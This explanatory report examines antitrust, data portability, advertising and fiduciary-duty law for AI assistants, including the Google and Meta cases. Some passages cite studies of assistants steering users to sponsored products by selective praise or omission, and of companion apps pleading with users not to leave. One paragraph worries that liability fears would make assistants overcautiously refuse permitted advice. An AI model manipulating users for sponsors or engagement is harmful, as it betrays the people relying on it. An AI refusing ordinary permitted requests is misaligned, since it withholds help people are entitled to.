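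A free service can harm users through worse answers, more advertising or less privacy. Courts accept this in principle. In the American case against Google's search monopoly, the judge's 2024 ruling cited an internal study in which Google found that it could make its results significantly worse without losing search revenue. He treated the ability to lower quality without losing users, like the ability to raise prices, as evidence of monopoly power. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case between Meta and the German competition authority that such authorities may consider breaches of data protection law when deciding whether a dominant company has abused its position.

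Proving that quality has suffered is hard because AI models keep improving. ChatGPT with ads in 2026 may well be better than ChatGPT without ads in 2024. A court would have to compare it with the assistant that stronger competition would have produced, which nobody can observe. Internal experiments, such as OpenAI's unpublished measurements of how ads affect users' trust, would help.

A case can also fail before a court decides whether quality fell. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argued that Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp had left users with worse service. A judge ruled against the FTC in November 2025 because it had not shown that Meta still held a monopoly, given competition from TikTok and YouTube. The FTC has appealed, and Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law* reports that the US Chamber of Commerce has urged the appeals court not to revive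 the case.

#### Customers who are already locked in

The Supreme Court's 1992 *Kodak* decision is the main American precedent on locked-in customers. Kodak sold photocopiers and the parts to repair them. In the mid-1980s it stopped supplying parts to independent repair companies, some of which charged less than Kodak for service. Kodak argued that it couldn't exploit its customers because anyone buying a copier could choose another brand.

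The Court refused to accept this argument without a trial. Buyers may not be able to work out in advance what a machine will cost over its lifetime, and an owner may accept higher repair prices to avoid replacing an expensive machine. A company that faces strong competition for new customers can therefore still have power over its existing ones.

The closest parallel in AI may be Anthropic's April 2026 decision to restrict the use of other companies' agents on flat-rate Claude subscriptions, after people had built routines around those agents. But subscribers could cancel within a month, while Kodak's customers owned expensive machines. Replit, which spent far more than any subscriber, moved most of its work to OpenAI in days.

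Later courts have also narrowed *Kodak*. In Epic Games' case against Apple, a federal appeals court said in 2023 that such a claim requires evidence that customers generally did not know about the restriction when they bought the product. It also requires significant switching costs and real difficulty in estimating the product's lifetime cost. A provider that announces restrictive terms at the start is therefore safer from such a claim than one that adds them later, even if both make it equally hard to leave.

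There is a good argument for these limits. Every company has some power over customers who have learned to use its product. If that power alone made a company a monopolist, courts would have to supervise a great deal of ordinary product design.

### Google's search case and AI assistants

The Google case began in 2020 over payments that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers. By the time the court chose remedies, chatbots had become a possible threat to search. U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) therefore applied several of them to Google's Gemini app. Google may not:

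- license its app store or other apps only to companies that also install Gemini;
- make payments for placing one app depend on placing another;
- make payments depend on keeping Gemini on a device for more than a year;
- stop a partner from distributing a rival assistant.

A phone maker can now take Google's money for search and install ChatGPT or Claude as well. Google can still pay for Gemini's placement, because Judge Amit Mehta thought a ban on payments would seriously harm the phone makers and browser developers that rely on the money. He also declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, offer users a screen for choosing a search engine, or stop favouring its own products.

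AI companies can also qualify for some of Google's search data. Assistants need this data because they search the web to keep their answers accurate, and Google once refused OpenAI's request for help with this. The judge widened the definition of a "qualified competitor" so that companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity could apply. They must meet security standards and plan to compete in search or against it.

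Badini (2025), in *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*, writes that the final judgment of December 2025 limits default-search deals to one year and bars automatic renewal. The judgment also lets qualified competitors show Google's search results for five years while they build their own systems, but they may not train language models on those results.

Judge Mehta found strong competition in generative AI, with many new entrants, plenty of capital and no lasting lead in quality. The same opinion records OpenAI's estimate that it had about 85% of the American market in December 2024. Both can be true if consumers are willing to leave ChatGPT, but there is little good evidence on whether they are.

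Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports that Google wants the appeals court to reverse the ruling that it broke the law. The government wants stronger remedies and objects to Google sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports that a group of states has asked for a ban on paying for default placement. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Judge Mehta has said he may reconsider a payment ban if his remedies don't restore competition.

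This case gives little support to the idea that thin margins lead to lock-in. Google paid for its default positions out of very high profits from search advertising, and a company with thin margins could not have matched those payments.

### Meta's assistant in WhatsApp

Until January 2026, people could talk to ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke inside WhatsApp, according to *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026). In October 2025, WhatsApp's owner, Meta, had announced new terms that excluded general-purpose assistants other than its own. In March 2026 it let rivals back in for a fee, which the European Commission considered so high that it amounted to another ban.

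On 9 June 2026, the European Commission announced an order that Meta restore free access to WhatsApp while the Commission investigates (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The Commission has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law, but it found that Meta appeared to be abusing a dominant position and that waiting for a final decision could do irreparable harm to competition. If Meta disobeys, it faces a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover.

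Much of the Commission's case rests on Meta having previously given rivals access. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants?* explains that when a company refuses access for the first time, the Commission generally has to show that competitors cannot do without it. The test is easier to meet when a company withdraws access it had already granted. The easier test protects businesses that relied on the access, but it could make other platforms more cautious about granting access.

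Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). It argued that OpenAI and other very large companies would get free use of a product that ordinary European businesses pay for. The objection has some merit, since OpenAI can afford a reasonable fee. But assistants had free access under Meta's earlier terms, and a high fee would hurt small companies like Luzia most. A fee based on Meta's costs might suit both sides, though the Commission would have to decide what those costs are.

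Meta can also point out that ChatGPT gained more than a billion weekly users mostly through its own app and website. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the full decision rejects Meta's argument that rivals don't need WhatsApp. However, the Commission will have to meet a higher standard of proof in the main case.

*Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp* (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026) reported in August that Meta had taken the order to court. Meta has a precedent in its favour. In 2001 the Commission issued a similar order against the data company IMS Health, and the court suspended it within months. Unless the court intervenes, the order against Meta lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest.

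Italy's competition authority had opened its own case over the prominent place Meta gave its assistant in WhatsApp, and had temporarily blocked the terms that excluded rivals. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta* reports that the authority closed the case in June 2026, without clearing Meta, because the Commission had extended its investigation to cover Italy.

Meta is very profitable, so thin margins are a poor explanation here too. It controlled a popular service and had an assistant to promote.

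### Is AI repeating platform concentration?

Joel Thayer and Asad Ramzanali, two technology policy specialists, told the appeals court in the Google case that Google's search monopoly supplied the money, data and computing power for its AI. PPC Land's *Google faces bipartisan brief urging tougher remedy* summarizes their evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took 88% of the revenue from metered access to models in late 2025, and Nvidia supplies at least 80% of AI chips. Google has also invested in Anthropic and sells computing to OpenAI, so it earns money even when rivals succeed.

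The American Economic Liberties Project's *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026) says Google is using default payments to dominate AI the way it dominated search. Like Thayer and Ramzanali, it points to the January 2026 deal in which Apple chose Gemini to power Siri. Supplying a model differs from buying a default position, but both give Google a place on the iPhone that a small rival would struggle to win.

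In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), the economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve it more cheaply than several could.

On the other side, Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* argues that generative AI, not courts or regulators, has given Google serious competition. The rapid turnover of leading models and the discounts of 2026 support this view. Three companies can share 88% of revenue and still compete fiercely, as Rippling and Replit found when OpenAI undercut Anthropic.

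The optimistic account fits software developers better than consumers, many of whom will use whatever assistant comes with their phone or messaging app. Rules on distribution would therefore help consumers more than further price competition among models.

### Rights to move data

Three European laws give people or businesses some right to move their data:

| Law | Who must comply | What it covers | Does it cover what an assistant infers? |
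|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Any provider that offers an assistant to people in the EU | Personal data the user has provided, in a machine-readable format | Probably not, but users can ask for a copy under a separate right of access |
| Digital Markets Act | Very large platforms, for services the Commission has designated | Data the user has provided or generated, free and with continuous access | Unclear |
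| Data Act | Providers of cloud and similar computing services | Data a customer puts in, gets out or helps to generate | Possibly, unless the provider can claim a trade secret |

European data protection authorities read the GDPR's portability right as covering what people type and what a service observes them doing, but not what it infers about them. If someone tells ChatGPT about three failed job interviews and it saves the note "fears failure in career decisions," they have a right to take the messages to another assistant but may not have a right to take the note. The new assistant could often infer something similar from the messages.

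The Digital Markets Act gives stronger rights to fewer people. Its first designations, in 2023 and 2024, included no AI chatbot. The act can cover virtual assistants, but the Commission has to designate each service separately and defend its choice. In June 2026 the General Court of the European Union (2026) upheld Meta's designation for Messenger but annulled it for Marketplace. Strict rules can also delay products. Apple blamed the act for holding back its new Siri in the EU, but the Commission rejected this, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*.

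The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers switch and bans switching charges from January 2027. The Act may help a company that has built an agent on a provider's cloud, but it is less certain whether it also covers a person's ordinary chatbot account.

The main objection to all these rights is security. Wider access could also weaken the incentive to keep memories accurate, as it does in the model by Chen and colleagues.

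#### What happened with telephone numbers

The best evidence on whether portability lowers prices comes from rules that let customers keep their phone number when they switch companies. Viard found that American toll-free prices fell after such a rule took effect, and studies of mobile phones have mostly had similar results.

In *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* (2011), Minjung Park studied American mobile plans after a number portability rule took effect in November 2003. Within seven months, prices fell by about 1% for plans with the fewest minutes, 5% for medium plans and 7% for the largest. Daegon Cho, Pedro Ferreira and Rahul Telang studied 15 EU countries and estimated that portability lowered prices by at least 4.6%. Customers did better than the two-period example predicts, because free switching in that example changes when people pay but not how much they pay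 in total.

How quickly people can switch also matters. Sean Lyons compared countries in *Measuring the Benefits of Mobile Number Portability* (2006) and found lower prices and more switching where moving a phone number took five days or less, but not where it took longer. Today's memory imports between AI services are that fast, but they are often incomplete.

Portability may not help smaller companies. Mengze Shi, Jeongwen Chiang and Byong-Duk Rhee argued in 2006, using evidence from Hong Kong, that letting mobile customers keep their phone numbers when they switch can help large networks grow if calls within a network are cheaper than calls to other networks. AI assistants have no such discounts, but users who can switch freely may still choose the largest provider if it has the best product.

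On a $20 subscription, a 5% price cut would save a dollar a month. The benefit could be smaller because an assistant's memory, unlike a phone number, does not work equally well with every provider. It could be larger if easier switching discouraged providers from making answers worse, an effect the telephone studies did not measure. Free users pay nothing, so they could benefit only through better answers, fewer ads or more privacy.

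### Advertising and manipulative design

Existing consumer law covers hidden sponsorship better than it covers the other harms. US law bans deceptive business practices, and FTC staff wrote in 2023 that people should know when a commercial relationship influences an AI's answer. EU law bans undisclosed paid search rankings and paid promotion disguised as editorial content. A company whose assistant recommended a flight because an airline had paid for it, without disclosing the payment, would be taking a serious legal risk in both the US and the EU.

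Disclosure may not protect users much, though. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, more than half of the people who saw labels and a warning still chose a sponsored book. A company could comply with a labelling rule and keep most of its influence over what users choose. Limits on the number of ads may not help either, since they can leave users better or worse off in the model by Ji and colleagues.

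The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, but only where it distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A companion app that keeps a user talking for 90 seconds after they try to say goodbye probably falls below that threshold, even if it does so every night. The EU's Digital Services Act bans manipulative interface design on online platforms, but a chatbot that people talk to privately may not count as one.

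The planned Digital Fairness Act could fill some of these gaps. The Commission consulted the public in 2025 on manipulative and addictive design and unfair personalization, and its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so new duties are probably years away. Lawmakers will find it difficult to define addictive design without also banning features that people find useful, such as an offer to continue a task.

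#### Children and companion apps

In January 2026, soon after OpenAI announced its ads, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies with questions about advertising in chatbots. He has also proposed a bill against chatbot ads aimed at minors. OpenAI already promises not to show ads on the accounts of people under 18. A law would make that promise enforceable and extend it to other companies. But a provider has to know which users are under 18, and stricter age checks mean collecting more information about everyone.

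In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.ai, to explain how they test companion chatbots and earn money from users' engagement. The FTC used its power to study an industry, so the orders did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The answers could still reveal whether clingy replies come from company policy or from characters that users wrote.

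New York and California have laws on companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025 and requires operators to remind users regularly that the companion is not human and to have a plan for responding to users who mention suicide. California's took effect in January 2026 and imposes similar duties. It also requires operators to remind users they know are minors every three hours to take a break, and lets people harmed by a violation sue.

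These laws barely restrict the retention tactics that De Freitas and colleagues tested. A companion app can remind users every three hours that they are talking to software and still send messages pleading with them to stay. An earlier version of California's bill would have restricted reward techniques that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that provision.

### A duty to put the user first

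Lawyers and doctors are fiduciaries, which means they must act in the interests of the people who depend on their judgment. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, would apply a similar standard to companies whose assistants present themselves as advisers. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives a more detailed argument:

1. The developer decides how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it changes.
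2. Users can't inspect those decisions or protect themselves against them.
3. Users rely on the assistant more as they share more with it.
4. By designing a product that seems attentive and concerned for the user, the developer has in effect undertaken to act in the user's interest.

The last step matters most. Employers also control much that matters to their employees, but they aren't fiduciaries, because they haven't undertaken to put employees' interests first. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant meets the test if someone uses it for months and trusts it with personal information. The developer would then owe the user loyalty, care, good faith and candour.

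#### What it would forbid

In the flight experiment by Wu and colleagues, the sponsored Emirates flight cost more than twice as much as the Kuwait Airways flight. A loyal assistant could still suggest Emirates to someone who cared most about landing 70 minutes earlier, but not because of the commission. It also could not leave out the cheaper flight or describe it less favourably than it deserved, even if every word was true. A loyalty requirement would therefore cover the selective praise and omissions that rules against false advertising tend to miss.

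The two papers suggest different limits on conflicts of interest. Erickson would let a provider disclose a conflict, remove it or decline to advise. If a payday lender funded the platform, for example, the assistant would have to say so when someone asked about small-business loans. Lange draws on a stricter approach in fiduciary law, which requires the adviser to eliminate the conflict, neutralize it or stop acting for the client. The limits of disclosure in the book experiment favour the stricter approach.

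A labelled ad below an answer it did not affect is a harder case. The ad might be compatible with the duty of loyalty, but using saved memories about the user to choose it could still breach that duty. Erickson argues that a provider should not use private information in ways that harm the user, which would rule out advertising a high-interest loan to someone who had confided money problems.

#### Who is the client?

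An assistant on an airline's website works for the airline, and most customers probably understand that. Lange argues that the fiduciary duty depends on what the developer has led users to expect, so a developer would owe users less if its assistant is openly a sales agent than if it is presented as a trusted adviser. Companies might add disclaimers, but Lange notes that fiduciary law can hold a company to the impression its product gives, regardless of its terms.

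Clients can also have opposing interests. If two people in a divorce both ask ChatGPT for advice, OpenAI can't turn one of them away as a law firm would. It could keep the conversations separate and advise each person honestly, which is closer to what a doctor who treats both does. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work. When several companies control an assistant, he would divide the duties by what each controls, so the company that trains the model and the one that runs the service could both be responsible.

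#### How could anyone enforce it?

A user who sees one recommendation can't tell whether a sponsor influenced it, and an outside audit might need thousands of answers to detect a small bias. Lange's version of the duty partly avoids this problem because a developer can breach it even when no user has been harmed. A regulator could check whether advertising revenue or time spent in the app affects how a company trains its model, without proving that any particular answer was bad. The regulator would need access to internal records and would still have to decide how much influence is too much.

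A broad duty could also make assistants overcautious. Erickson argues that a loyal assistant asked for advice on vaping should explain the risks and still answer. Companies that fear lawsuits may find it safer to have their assistants refuse.

In 2019, the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a more basic objection to an earlier proposal to treat online platforms as fiduciaries. They argued that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that a business that depends on advertising earns money in ways that can conflict with its users' interests. A duty of loyalty would therefore be a modest burden for a provider funded by subscriptions, but a provider that relied on selling influence would have to change its business and might start charging people who now use its assistant for free.
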